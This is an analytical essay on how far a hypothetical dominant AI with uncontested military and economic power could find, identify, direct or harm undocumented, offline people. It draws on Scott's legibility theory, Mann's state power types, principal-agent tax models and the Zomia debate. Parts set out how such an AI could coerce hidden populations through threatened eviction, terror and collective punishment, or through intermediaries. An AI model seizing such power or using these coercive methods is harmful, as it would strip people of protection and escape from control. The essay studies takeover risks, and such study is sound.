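# How far a dominant AI could reach into undocumented and offline human life

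## What the question asks and the terms it uses

A farmer in a hill district grows maize and beans on two acres that her family has worked for three generations. She has no birth certificate and no title to the land. She sells her surplus for cash at a weekly market, owns no phone, and takes quarrels over water to a village elder. Her neighbours know a lot about her, but officials in the capital have no file on her.

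Many people live wholly or partly as she does. The question is how far a dominant AI, meaning one with military and economic power that nobody could contest, could reach into such lives. What could it learn about the farmer, and what could it make her do, or do to her? The power to win wars doesn't obviously settle this, since many governments that could have destroyed a village knew very little about who lived in it.

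### The terms

Legibility is the degree to which people, property and activity appear in records that a distant authority can read and act on. The term comes from the political scientist James C. Scott. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Scott 2010) gives the example of a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns have a Durham Road too. These names work well enough locally but would cause an ambulance dispatcher a lot of trouble, and state maps label the road Route 77. So something can be clear to the people who live with it and still be illegible, either because it leaves no record or because an outsider can't interpret the record it leaves, such as a tally of debts notched on a doorpost.

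Census ages give a rough measure of legibility. Where people don't know their birth dates, the ages they report cluster on numbers ending in 0 and 5. The farmer would probably tell a census-taker that she is forty. *No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, 2023) uses a dataset built on this pattern to compare how well states know their populations.

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory. According to vom Hau and colleagues, scholars largely agree on this definition but disagree about which part of state capacity matters most. Two parts matter for the farmer. Identification capacity is the ability to know who and where people are and what they own, and enforcement capacity is the ability to impose consequences on people the government has already identified. The "information capacity" that vom Hau and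 colleagues study is broader than identification because it includes knowledge of the population as a whole. For example, a good sample survey could estimate how many people in the farmer's district grow beans without anyone in the capital learning her name.

Her trade is part of the informal economy, which means lawful work and trade that in practice is not registered, taxed or covered by labour law. The term does not include smuggling or theft.

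Indirect rule means governing through local chiefs, landlords or other intermediaries who know the people concerned. *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2011) places direct and indirect rule on a continuum according to how much authority the stronger party delegates. The easiest way for the capital to tax the farmer's village is to demand a lump sum from the elder and let him decide who pays. *On the Origins of Direct Rule* studies armed groups in eastern Congo that began by delegating parts of their rule to village chiefs. As the chiefs' efforts made the groups more legitimate, the groups collected more taxes themselves and replaced the chiefs in administering justice. On this reading, indirect rule is a stopgap for rulers who lack information or legitimacy, and an AI that had both would have little use for the elder. But armed groups in one region are limited evidence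 for a general claim.

A dominant AI is an AI system, or an institution run by AI systems, with uncontested military and economic power, whether or not humans direct it. The nearest established idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation. A superintelligent machine or a democratic world republic could be a singleton. The definition of a dominant AI is less demanding, because including effective control over taxation would come close to settling the farmer's case by definition.

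This report assumes a dominant AI without claiming that one will exist. Bostrom considered it an open question whether a singleton will ever form, though he thought it more likely than not, and he noted that wider use of cryptography might make some kinds harder to establish. The assumption is useful because it avoids that dispute, and because if even an unchallengeable AI couldn't do something to the farmer, a weaker one presumably couldn't either.

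### Five forms of reach

Reach is the ability to affect people. It takes five forms: finding, identifying, understanding, directing and harming them. An authority can have one without the others.

Finding the farmer means learning where she is. An overhead camera can locate her house and field, and a visitor walking up the path can locate the woman herself, but neither provides her name. Identifying her means establishing which person she is and connecting her with whatever else the authority has on file. The authority has nothing on file about her, so a person or machine has to go to the village, take a photograph or fingerprint, and start a record.

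An outsider may also have a name but no location. Scott takes an example from the film *Witness*, in which a detective is looking for an Amish boy and has only a name. He tries the telephone directory, but the Amish don't use phones, and many of them share the same few surnames. He gets no further until the boy's mother helps him. Scott calls such a helper a "local tracker" and points out that the tracker can easily manipulate an outsider who has no independent source of information.

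Understanding a person takes more than knowing her location and name. Suppose the farmer leaves one strip of land unploughed because she has promised it to a cousin, and sells her beans early, at a poor price, because school fees are due that month. From the air the strip looks idle, and in a table of market prices the sale looks foolish. Seeing the reasons takes local knowledge, which is practical knowledge of particular people and places that is hard to write down. Scott calls it metis. People have usually gained it by living in the place or asking someone who does. VoxDev's *Tax capacity* reports that in Kananga, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, city chiefs who collected taxes outperformed the state's own agents because they knew more about the potential taxpayers. An AI might gain the same knowledge by listening for a long time, but it would need a device in the village to listen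 with, and the farmer has no phone.

Directing the farmer means getting her to do something she wouldn't otherwise do, such as plant cotton instead of beans or pay a land tax. The order has to reach her in a language she speaks, someone has to check at harvest that she planted the cotton, and she has to face a penalty for refusing. Identifying her isn't enough. In *Becoming Legible to the State*, Okunogbe reports a randomized experiment in Liberia with property tax notices, some of which carried the owner's name and a photograph of the property. These details raised the share of owners who paid from 2 percent to over 8 percent, but only when the notice also set out the penalties for not paying. Even then, roughly nine in ten owners didn't pay.

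A blunter way to direct people is to change their circumstances. If a government withdraws the banknotes the farmer trades in, or closes the road to the market, she will change what she does without receiving an order, and nobody needs to know her name. But an authority that doesn't understand her will have trouble predicting what she does instead.

Of the five forms, harm can require the least information. An army that shells the valley, or an engineer who dams the river above it, can ruin the farmer without knowing that she exists. Harming her while sparing the family next door is much more demanding, because the attacker must find and identify her, and must have a sufficiently precise weapon to use while that information is still true. An authority therefore doesn't need to achieve the other four forms before it can harm someone.

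They do reinforce one another, though. A file, once opened, serves many purposes. Vom Hau and colleagues describe this as an economy of scope. A government that has carried out a census and drawn up a land register finds it cheaper to tax, conscript and plan public health, and it can reuse the staff it has trained. For example, an official who photographs a farmer for a seed subsidy has also done much of the work for a future draft board.

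### Offline and illegible

"Offline" means without regular use of the internet. It is different from "illegible", though the two are easy to confuse, particularly in the farmer's case, since she is both.

A retired bus driver of eighty, for example, might never have been online. But if the pension office pays him every month, his clinic keeps his medical records, and his address is on the electoral roll, an official with access to those files could find him the same day. A language tutor of twenty-five might be on her phone all day, finding her pupils through a messaging app and taking payment in cash. Several companies would hold detailed records of her days, but the tax office would have no record of her income.

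The tutor's illegibility is largely due to who has the data. Anyone who read her messages could estimate her earnings reasonably well, but the tax office doesn't have the messages and in many countries may not freely look at them. Some of this illegibility is deliberate. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* describes legally protected privacy as how constitutional democracies respond to the risks of making people legible. A dominant AI could presumably seize the messages and disregard the law, so this kind of illegibility seems to offer weak protection against it.

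Having the data wouldn't guarantee a correct picture of her, however. Rinehart (2024), in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, cites a 2019 Pew Research Center survey about the categories Facebook assigned to its users for advertisers. It found that 27 percent of users felt their categories misrepresented them, and another 11 percent had no categories at all. Rinehart's conclusion that over a third of users are effectively illegible to Facebook seems too strong, because the survey tested crude advertising labels from several generations of technology ago, and he himself accepts that user data can accurately predict such things as religious views and sexual orientation. His evidence supports the narrower point that a system can hold a great deal of data on someone and still act on a mistaken description of her.

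The farmer's illegibility is of a tougher kind. There are no messages to seize, so someone would have to go and create the data.

### Why evidence about states, and where it may fail

No dominant AI exists to study, but governments have spent centuries trying to find, count, tax, conscript and resettle people who often preferred to be left alone, and historians can see where these efforts failed. Armed groups, landlords and large companies provide similar evidence.

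How much of this applies to an AI depends on what caused each limit. If officials couldn't tax the farmer's harvest because no record of it existed, an AI would start without that record too, but if the problem was that the capital had forty clerks, the AI's position might be entirely different. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be as rigid, inefficient and unimaginative as people consider large human bureaucracies to be, though he allows that some might be. At least four limits on states may apply less to an AI, or not at all.

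A state is short of clerks and police. Software can run in many copies, so a dominant AI could read and cross-check files with very little effort. The Belfer Center's *Seeing Like a Data Structure* argues that AI tools can already turn raw data into "a semblance of legibility" without a human compiling or even reading the result. But states weren't always limited by the number of clerks in the capital. Vom Hau and colleagues found that the first statistical offices in nineteenth-century Argentina and Chile made large gains with a handful of officials, because provincial governors did much of the collecting and the Catholic Church already kept records of births and deaths. An AI could get that kind of local presence only by installing sensors and machines or by working through people.

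A state also depends on human agents, who may disobey, take bribes or serve somebody else. In *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010), a reply to Scott, the economist Brad DeLong recalls that the emperor Justinian worried that his soldiers were becoming private enforcers for the great landlords. One of those landlords, Flavius Apion, whose men beat tenants who displeased him, also headed Justinian's bureaucracy. The same unreliability can protect people. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments stay aligned with human interests partly because soldiers can refuse orders and officials use discretion in applying the law. They write that AI systems in those posts would not take bribes or build their own power bases "if successfully controlled". A dominant AI would therefore have to control its own copies and subsystems, and nobody knows how hard that would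 be. If it governed through village elders, they might also disobey it or serve somebody else.

It also matters whether the AI needs people. States have relied on their subjects for labour, taxes and military service, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this reliance pushed rulers towards public education and wider political rights. They contrast this with the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws the same parallel but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers spend heavily to keep their citizens loyal. An AI with its own factories and weapons might need neither people's labour nor their loyalty. Governments have mostly wanted to know about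 people like the farmer in order to tax or conscript them, so an AI that needed nothing from her would have less reason to look for her, but also less reason to be careful with her.

Finally, a state has neighbours. People have escaped bad rulers by crossing a border, and a badly run state may fall behind a better-run one or be invaded. Bostrom counts emigration and foreign intervention among the checks that would not operate under a bad singleton. The farmer could still leave her valley, but she could not move to a place under another government.

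## Theories of why rulers need to see the people they rule

Governments with armies that could destroy a farming village have still spent heavily, often against fierce resistance, to learn their subjects' names, field boundaries and harvests. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) gives the best-known explanation. Scott argues that premodern governments knew so little about their subjects' wealth, land and whereabouts that they could tax only crudely. In seventeenth-century France, no community paid more than a third of its assessment for the main direct land tax. The crown made up the shortfall by selling offices, taking forced loans, and quartering soldiers in towns, which often ruined the towns.

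### How officials made people legible

Weights and measures were one obstacle. A *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in Precy-sous-Thil. A lord who didn't dare raise a customary rent could collect it in a bigger basket, and the historian Witold Kula, Scott's source here, estimates that the bushel used for the main feudal rent grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. So an official in Paris who read that a district had harvested ten thousand bushels didn't know how much grain that was. He had to ask the local nobles and clergy, who had reason to mislead him. Standard units let him compare districts without relying on their answers.

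Land was harder for officials to record. In some Russian villages before the revolution, a household might work ten to fifteen separate strips, spread across the different kinds of soil. As families grew or shrank, the villagers reallocated the strips by moving a few stakes. This system was useless to a tax official because no strip had a lasting owner he could bill. His remedy was the cadastral map, which marks out every parcel of land and links it to someone who owes the tax. Officials mostly imposed individual ownership to make the land fit the map, rather than mapping the arrangements they found. In Russia they largely failed, and during the First World War they still knew so little about who owned what that their levies ruined some farmers while others hoarded grain.

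Surnames made people easier for the state to identify, as maps did for land. Scott imagines a medieval English tax collector facing a crowd of men, nine in ten of whom have one of the same six first names. Florence tried in 1427 to list its subjects and their wealth, but the project collapsed. A third of households in the city gave a second name of some kind, compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. In 1849, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Clavería, ordered local officials to assign surnames from a catalogue. A full list of taxpayers was forecast to cost perhaps 20,000 pesos to make and to bring in at least 100,000 a year. Teachers had to stop pupils using any other name, and officials had to reject documents that lacked the new one. But clerks rarely wrote down people's old names, so it became very hard to trace who had owned land or paid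 tax before the change.

A census adds such facts together. The marquis de Vauban, proposing one to Louis XIV in 1686, promised that the king could review the condition of his whole realm in an hour without leaving his office. Once a government has records of names and land parcels, and standard units of measurement, it can bill a particular person for an amount she can pay or call up men of a certain age, so it no longer has to quarter soldiers on the whole town.

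### What the records leave out

These records are useful because they leave most things out. A cadastral map of the farmer's land would show its boundaries and her name, but not the strip she has promised to her cousin, or the neighbours' right to graze goats there after the harvest. If a court treated the map as complete, the cousin would lose his strip.

Scott's larger claim is that the omitted details often keep an arrangement working. His main example is German forestry, where foresters who wanted timber cleared away everything else and planted pure stands of Norway spruce. The first generation grew very well, largely because the old mixed forest had built up the soil, but growth then fell steeply. The foresters ended up providing nest boxes for birds and having schoolchildren tend ant colonies. Workplaces similarly depend on unrecorded habits, so employees can nearly halt production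 by following the rulebook to the letter.

Simplified records don't usually end in catastrophe. For a full disaster, such as Soviet collectivisation or the forced villagisation of Tanzania, Scott thinks four conditions have to coincide:

- officials have made society legible enough to reorganise;
- they hold what he calls a high-modernist ideology, an excessive confidence that experts can redesign social life on scientific lines;
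- an authoritarian state is willing and able to impose the design by force;
- civil society is too weak to resist, often after a war, a revolution or an economic collapse.

A dominant AI would by definition have the force, and people who couldn't contest its power might well be too weak to stop it. No one knows whether it would share the high modernists' overconfidence. The remaining condition is legibility, so on Scott's account the lack of a file on the farmer would give her some protection against this kind of disaster, at least until the AI created one.

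An AI may not have to simplify as officials do. Software could store the separate customs of ten thousand villages, which officials can't keep in their heads, so a dominant AI wouldn't need to abolish the Russian strips to make sense of its tax roll. But Scott adds that officials also simplify because they want only a few things, such as revenue and recruits. An AI whose only goal was to collect the farmer's beans might ignore everything else about her, however much it could store. Scott also compares a cadastral map to a still photograph of a river. Customs shift whenever villagers renegotiate them, so an AI would have to keep updating its records.

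His evidence is weak grounds for judging how often such schemes fail, because he set out to explain failures and could choose cases from the whole of history. Some of the failures also have simpler explanations. A collective farm will do badly if nobody on it gains by working hard, whatever the planners know about the soil. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999) places the book in the Austrian economists' long argument against central planning, which includes Friedrich Hayek's point that no planner can gather knowledge spread among so many people.

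### Despotic and infrastructural power

The kings Scott describes knew little about their subjects but were still powerful in some ways. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to penetrate society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann's example is a Red Queen who shouts "off with his head". She gets her wish at once if the man is in front of her, but she has trouble reaching him once he is out of sight.

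A ruler can have a great deal of despotic power and very little of the other kind. The Chinese emperor in principle owned all of China and could do as he wished with anyone in it, but he had no way of taxing each subject's income. Modern democracies are the reverse. Their politicians can't simply kill or expropriate their opponents, yet the tax office can take a share of wages before the worker receives them, without the consent of her neighbours or kin. Mann says that no state could do this before about 1850. He combines the two kinds of power into four types of state:

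| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

The gap between the two kinds of power is logistical. Mann lists the techniques involved: a central division of labour, literacy, coinage and standard measures, and fast transport and communication. A ruler cannot create these in the farmer's valley by decree. They are part of a society's general development, so they do not belong to the state alone. Rulers therefore tend to reach furthest where people already write, use money and travel for their own purposes. The language tutor, for example, has already paid for a channel through which an authority could reach her.

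By definition, a dominant AI would have as much despotic power as any ruler in history. Its infrastructural power would vary from place to place, and in the farmer's valley the AI would start out in the imperial box of the table. It might not stay there long, because it could use its uncontested economic power to pay for roads, phone masts and machines. Such a shift would fit Mann's history, in which infrastructural power has grown over the long run while despotic power has risen and fallen.

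But he also suggests that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural power in exchange for despotic power, since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He makes this point in passing and does not measure the effect. If he is right, part of infrastructural power is other people's willing cooperation, and an AI that lost that cooperation would have to do more of the work itself.

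### Visible and hidden harvests

*Geography, Transparency, and Institutions* (Mayshar, Moav and Neeman, 2017) models a ruler who already has a monopoly of force and lacks only information. This makes the model unusually relevant to a dominant AI.

In the model, each plot has one tenant, and the harvest is large only if the tenant works hard and the season is good. The ruler sees the harvest but not the effort or the season, so a small harvest might mean laziness or bad luck. He also gets a signal about the season, such as the height of a river. The signal is worthless if it is right only half the time, but if it is always right, a small harvest in a good season proves that the tenant shirked.

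The ruler can pay a bonus for a large harvest, and he can threaten to evict a tenant whose harvest is small when the signal points to a good season. If he evicts a tenant, he loses output while he finds and trains a replacement. He will also sometimes evict a hardworking tenant by mistake, because the season was bad and the signal was wrong. If *g* is the chance of a good season and *s* is the accuracy of the signal, this happens with probability (1 − *g*)(1 − *s*). With good seasons four years in five and a signal that is right 70 percent of the time, a hardworking tenant faces a 6 percent chance of eviction each year (0.2 × 0.3). If the signal is right 95 percent of the time, the chance falls to 1 percent.

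When the signal is poor, the ruler does best to rely on the bonus and never evict anyone, so the tenant effectively owns the land. If the tenant needs *e* to compensate her for hard work, the bonus has to be *e*/*g*, because she receives it only in good seasons. Once the signal is accurate enough, the ruler also threatens eviction, which lets him pay a smaller bonus.

Mayshar and colleagues illustrate this with numbers chosen to resemble ancient farming. The average crop is 1, hard work counts as a loss of 0.1 to the tenant, and the ruler loses two average crops when he replaces a tenant. The switch then comes when the signal is right about 84 percent of the time. Below that level the ruler takes 0.30 of the average crop. With a perfect signal he takes 0.37, and what the tenant has left after subtracting her living needs and the 0.1 for work falls from 0.10 to 0.03. The tenant therefore gains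 when her harvest is hard to judge, even though the ruler has all the soldiers.

The same logic applies between a king and his governor. Suppose the governor collects the taxes and can report a bad year when the year was good. If the king can't check, his best policy is to leave the governor in office and accept a bad year's revenue every year, while the governor keeps the surplus from good years. If the king has accurate information about the district, he can collect more by threatening to dismiss the governor.

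The model therefore predicts heavier taxation, less secure tenure and a stronger central state where officials can easily judge the harvest. Mayshar and colleagues find this pattern in the ancient Near East. In Egypt, harvests depended on the Nile's flood, and officials were recording its height by the third millennium BCE. Peasants had no secure tenure, the few surviving private leases ran for a single year, and in the early Old Kingdom the pharaoh could dismiss his governors. In southern Mesopotamia, the city elites controlled the canals and knew the fields, but a distant king did not. Tenants worked the land there too, but the city elites survived repeated conquests, and Sargon of Akkad's unified state lasted less than two centuries. In the north, where rain was patchy and the ground uneven, even local lords couldn't judge a harvest well, and many families owned their land.

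Three civilisations are a weak test of a theory, particularly since some of the evidence on Egyptian tenancy dates from the medieval period and later. Statistical work on cereals and state formation covers many more societies.

For a dominant AI, the cost of replacing the tenant may matter more than the accuracy of its signal. In the model, a hidden harvest protects her only because wrongly evicting her is expensive for the ruler. With the numbers above, that protection disappears once replacing her costs less than about half an average crop, because the ruler then gains by threatening eviction even when his signal is worthless. An AI with its own farm machinery could easily be in that position, since it would not need her to work the land.

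### When identification is not enough

Mayshar and colleagues assume that the ruler can always punish a tenant he suspects. Many real governments can't. A condition simplified from the economists' model of tax evasion shows how much this matters.

Suppose a person owes a liability *T*. Let *p* be the chance that the authority identifies her if she doesn't pay, *q* the chance that identification leads to punishment, and *F* the penalty, counting everything she would lose. Her expected penalty for not paying is *p* × *q* × *F*, so she pays if

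*p* × *q* × *F* ≥ *T*.

Suppose a person owes *T* = 100, the penalty for evasion is *F* = 200, and the authority identifies every evader (*p* = 1) but punishes only one in ten (*q* = 0.1). Her expected penalty is 1 × 0.1 × 200 = 20, so she does better to keep her 100, even though the authority knows who she is. For her to pay, *p* × *q* must be at least 100/200, or 0.5. An authority that identifies every evader must therefore punish at least half of them. Identifying 70 percent of evaders and punishing 70 percent of those falls just short, because 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49. An authority that identifies fewer than half needs a heavier penalty, even if it punishes everyone it identifies.

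Because the two chances multiply, raising one achieves little while the other is close to zero. If *q* is 0.1, doubling *p* from 0.5 to 1 raises the expected penalty only from 10 to 20. The Liberian experiment with tax notices fits this, since identification alone didn't raise payment. The French land tax is harder to interpret. The crown had an assessment for each community but collected at most a third of it, which could have been because enforcement was weak or because the assessments were too ill-informed for anyone to meet.

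The condition leaves out a lot. Some people pay out of duty or because their neighbours do, and a farmer with no cash can't pay 100 whatever the penalty. People also act on what they believe the odds to be, so one well-publicised punishment can influence many of them. Still, the condition separates two tasks that would differ greatly for an AI. Software that matches photographs to names could raise *p* for millions of people at once, but each punishment is a separate act, and in the farmer's valley a person or machine has to be there to carry it out.

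Orders are harder to enforce than taxes, because the authority also has to judge whether a farmer has really obeyed. Statecraft's *The James C. Scott Memorial Episode*, a 2026 podcast conversation, describes tactics that Scott recorded among poor tenant rice farmers in a Malaysian village of about seventy households, where nobody was anonymous. They worked slowly, pretended not to understand, or agreed to do something and then didn't. An authority that ordered a farmer to grow cotton would likewise have to tell slow work from a bad season. These tactics had limits, though, and the new farming methods that the villagers resisted arrived in the end.

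### Rights, terror and intermediaries

Scott's critics reply that people often want officials to see them. The historian Simon Szreter points out that people can come to value a register that a government created for repressive reasons, as happened in early modern England. South Africa rolled out its child support grants and pensions quickly because it could use a registration system from the late apartheid years. Scott himself reports that French commoners petitioned the king for a single weight and a single measure because lords were cheating them with oversized baskets. DeLong, in Cato Unbound, quotes a letter to the landlord Flavius Apion from his tenant Anoup, who had lost his cattle and borrowed money. Anoup was legally free, but he called himself a slave and begged for mercy, and the emperor's inability to see what went on in the countryside did not help him.

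Scott concedes much of this. His starkest example is a map that Amsterdam's statistics office drew in May 1941, under Nazi occupation, with one dot for every ten Jews. It guided the round-ups, and the Nazis eventually deported 65,000 people. Scott observes that the same information could in principle have been used to feed them. Legibility lets a ruler do more to harm people or to help them, depending on the ruler's aims.

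The critics' point also makes the farmer's illegibility seem less likely to last. If the district office offered her a pension or a secure land title, she might go there and register herself. A dominant AI would have the resources to offer both, and she would have no guarantee about how it used her file afterwards.

The AI also would not have to repeat the long process of establishing surnames. Breckenridge (2021), in *Documentary government and mathematical identification*, reports that biometric identification linked to credit records is displacing faulty paper registers in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. He argues that paper and biometric systems affect ordinary people's agency differently. For the farmer, one difference is that a scanner can recognise her thumbprint even if she has no surname or address and can't read.

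Too much visibility may also harm the ruler. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* argues that people who expect extensive monitoring censor themselves and withdraw from public life, and that surveillance erodes the trust on which voluntary compliance depends. A government that loses people's goodwill must compensate with a higher *p* × *q*. This is a serious problem for a state with few police but may be a minor one for an AI with many machines.

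Other rulers have managed with hardly any records. Terror works by raising *F*. If soldiers threaten something the farmer would give 10,000 to avoid, a 1 percent chance of suffering it is enough to make her pay 100. But she must also be safer if she pays. Suppose the soldiers punish people who have paid at some rate *r*. The condition becomes

(*p* × *q* − *r*) × *F* ≥ *T*.

If they punish 5 percent of evaders and 4.5 percent of payers, paying lowers her risk of punishment by only half a percentage point. That reduction is worth 50 to her, so she keeps her money despite the brutality. A ruler who wants to collect taxes by terror therefore has to know who has paid, while one who only wants to empty the valley doesn't need to know.

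Collective punishment avoids some of this difficulty. In Egypt, whole villages were responsible for their taxes, so officials only needed to find the village and count the sacks. The villagers knew who was holding back and had a reason to pressure those people to pay. This works for things an outsider can count. Scott accepts that ignorance may not be fatal to a state that wants only a few tons of grain and a few conscripts, but he thinks it can be disabling when the state wants to change people's hygiene or the quality of their work.

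A ruler can also work through a landlord or an elder, and then needs to watch only one man, but gives up a share of the revenue and some control. Sargon placed his own officials beside the traditional rulers of the cities he had conquered, and the resulting power struggle helped destroy his state. In the Mekong Delta under French rule, Vietnamese secretaries and interpreters who understood the new land paperwork sometimes became landlords over whole villages of people who thought they had cleared free land.

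The elder in the farmer's village would be in the same position as the governor in the model. He could falsely tell the AI that the bean harvest had failed and keep the difference. Overhead images of the fields might be accurate enough to expose the lie, but they wouldn't show which families he had excused from paying, or why.

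## Historical cases of people beyond the reach of states

An elder who under-reports a harvest hides part of it from a ruler who knows where the village is. Some people have gone much further and lived where no ruler collected anything. The case scholars debate most is the hill country of Southeast Asia.

### Zomia

Scott (2009), in *The Art of Not Being Governed*, writes about Zomia, a region that takes in nearly all the land above about 300 metres from central Vietnam to northeastern India. The social scientist Willem van Schendel had coined the name a few years earlier. The region covers 2.5 million square kilometres and has about 100 million people from ethnic minorities. Scott argues that many of them descend from people who fled lowland kingdoms over the past two thousand years to escape slavery, conscription, taxes and war, and that much of their way of life served to keep those kingdoms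 at a distance. Lowlanders have tended to see them instead as leftovers from an earlier age.

His argument starts from a shortage of people. In 1600 Southeast Asia had about 5.5 people per square kilometre, against roughly 35 in India and China, so a farmer who disliked his king could find land elsewhere. The kings depended on irrigated rice, which concentrated people and grain in a small area near the capital, but some of these people left when a king demanded too much of them.

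The hills were hard to enter and to describe, which protected the people who moved there. According to a British report on hunting bandits in Burma, troops died of malaria in the jungle, and a column could only push through it and move on. A Chinese mapmaker in Guizhou province complained that one river might have fifty names within fifty kilometres.

Farming methods also made hill people hard to tax. Most practised shifting cultivation, clearing and burning a patch of forest, planting it for a few seasons and then moving to another. They might grow sixty or more kinds of plant, ripening at different times, and they also hunted and fished, so a tax collector could not easily work out what a household produced. Rice grown in flooded fields was easier to assess because it ripens all at once and is then stored in a granary.

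Scott thinks root crops were better still. Cassava and sweet potatoes can stay in the ground after they ripen, sometimes for up to two years, so a soldier who wants them has to dig them up one by one. In the 1980s, when Burma's military government was confiscating other crops at ruinous prices, many peasants secretly planted sweet potatoes, which the government had banned. The Hmong grew opium poppies, which thrive only above about 900 metres, while hill rice generally fails above 1,000. Maize grows a few hundred metres higher than the rice, so it let them live where officials were even less likely to come. Maize might let the farmer live higher up too, but it wouldn't be hard to count once it was ripe.

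Hill people could also move. French officials in Laos complained that whole villages disappeared when their duties grew too heavy, for example when they had to maintain a nearby road. During the Second World War the Jakun of Malaya fled upriver from the Japanese army, living largely on cassava, sweet potatoes and bananas. They ate their noisier roosters so the crowing wouldn't give them away.

Finally, states often had nobody to negotiate with. Colonial officials found hamlets where several "peoples" lived side by side, many residents spoke three or four languages, and some families had changed their ethnic identity within a generation. A government that can't deal with every household needs a chief who can speak for the others, deliver their grain and serve as a hostage if they don't pay. Scott borrows the phrase "jellyfish tribes" for groups that broke up into small bands, leaving a ruler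 no one through whom to control them. The British in Burma preferred autocratic chiefs. Governments that found no chief tried to create one, but his supposed subjects could ignore him.

Scott says his analysis makes little sense after the Second World War, and elsewhere gives 1950 as the limit. By then governments had railways, all-weather roads, telephones, aircraft and helicopters. They had also come to want the timber, minerals and hydroelectric sites in the hills, and cared more about controlling their borders. They moved lowlanders uphill in large numbers, and Vietnam ran campaigns in the 1950s and 1960s with names such as "Clear the Hills by Torchlight". Tooker and Baird, in *Introduction to the Special Forum*, compare four groups of shifting cultivators in Asian borderlands and argue that the arrival of the modern state affected them in similar ways under very different governments.

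A dominant AI would start with everything on Scott's list. Zomia is therefore better evidence about the limits of armies on foot than about limits on rulers in general. The jellyfish defence looks weaker still because it relied on officials being unable to bargain with ten thousand households. Software could bargain with each household separately, provided it could reach each one through a device or a visitor.

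### The historians' objections

In *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia?*, Lieberman (2010) found no Burmese-language sources in Scott's notes. Scott had used some translations, but he cited only four of the more than 10,000 royal orders in the main published collection. Lieberman also lists factual errors. For example, Scott estimated that a precolonial court could extract grain and labour from up to about 300 kilometres away, but Burma's last dynasty took large rice levies from districts 700 kilometres away.

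The more damaging objection is that there is little evidence of people fleeing states for the hills. Scott describes Burmese peasants in the early nineteenth century who abandoned their fields and took up shifting cultivation under a king who was conquering neighbours and building pagodas. According to Lieberman, Scott's source doesn't say that they went to the hills. Other evidence concerns people who left China rather than a Southeast Asian kingdom, or who moved from one hill area to another. Large migrations from southern China into the peninsula seem to have come only in the 1860s to 1890s, near the end of the two thousand years that Scott's account is supposed to cover. Understanding Society's *Zomia reconsidered* (2010) quotes Lieberman's conclusion that, except perhaps in central Vietnam, there is "a rather limited record of displacement and flight".

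Scott's defenders can reply, with some justification, that people who flee a government usually leave no record of it, and some hill peoples do have oral traditions of flight. But Burmese officials reported in detail on people who moved without permission, so their reports would probably contain more evidence of flight to the hills if large numbers had gone there.

People may also have lived in the hills for reasons largely unrelated to states. Lieberman points to the interior of Borneo, where people practised shifting cultivation and spoke many local languages with no predatory lowland state nearby. Highland New Guinea is perhaps a clearer example, because slave raiders and traders from outside hardly touched it. If the same habits appear where there was no state to avoid, avoiding a state can't be the general explanation for them. These habits could still have helped people avoid states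 wherever states did appear.

The hills also had rulers. Sadan (2010), a historian of the Kachin of northern Burma, notes that many Kachin chiefs could read and write and used these skills in dealing with neighbouring powers. Even where villagers had violently overthrown a chief, people were still ranked by kinship and ritual. Michaud, in *Editorial*, adds that several peoples of Yunnan have kept chronicles in their own scripts for centuries. *The Five Buddha Districts on the Yunnan-Burma Frontier* describes monks who escaped the Qing government's strict religious orthodoxy and then became chieftains. Some highlands produced kingdoms, such as the Merina kingdom of Madagascar, which Pepinsky (2015), in *When Do Civilizations Climb Mountains?*, singles out as a striking exception.

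An ordinary hill family that paid nothing to a lowland king might still owe labour to a chief. It might also lose a daughter to slave raiders from another hill group. Lieberman notes that these raiders kept many of their captives instead of selling them to the lowlands.

### What survives

Scott's critics reject his claim that flight made hill society what it was. They don't deny that lowland kings had trouble ruling the hills, and Sadan accepts that some people fled there. A review in Connections concludes that Scott was much better at casting doubt on the old account of backward tribes than at proving his own, which seems about right.

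The history of the Ifugao of the northern Philippines supports only part of Scott's argument. People did find refuge in the mountains there, but they fed themselves with irrigated rice, the crop that Scott associates with obedience to kings. *Do mountains kill states?* (Leadbetter and Sastrawan, 2023) draws on a decade of excavations in the area. Before 1300 the villagers at one site ate mostly starchy crops such as taro and yams. After the Spanish invaded in 1565, refugees seem to have arrived from the lowlands, and the Ifugao took them in and built irrigated rice terraces on an enormous scale, up to 1,500 metres above sea level. The extra food helped them resist the Spanish for most of the colonial period.

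Rice terraces that cover a mountainside are about as visible as farming can be, so the Spanish could find the harvest. They failed because they couldn't get an army up there and hold the area. In the earlier formula, *p* was high and *q* was low. Satellite images would add little to a ruler's power over people in that position, but an army of machines that didn't tire or catch malaria might add a lot.

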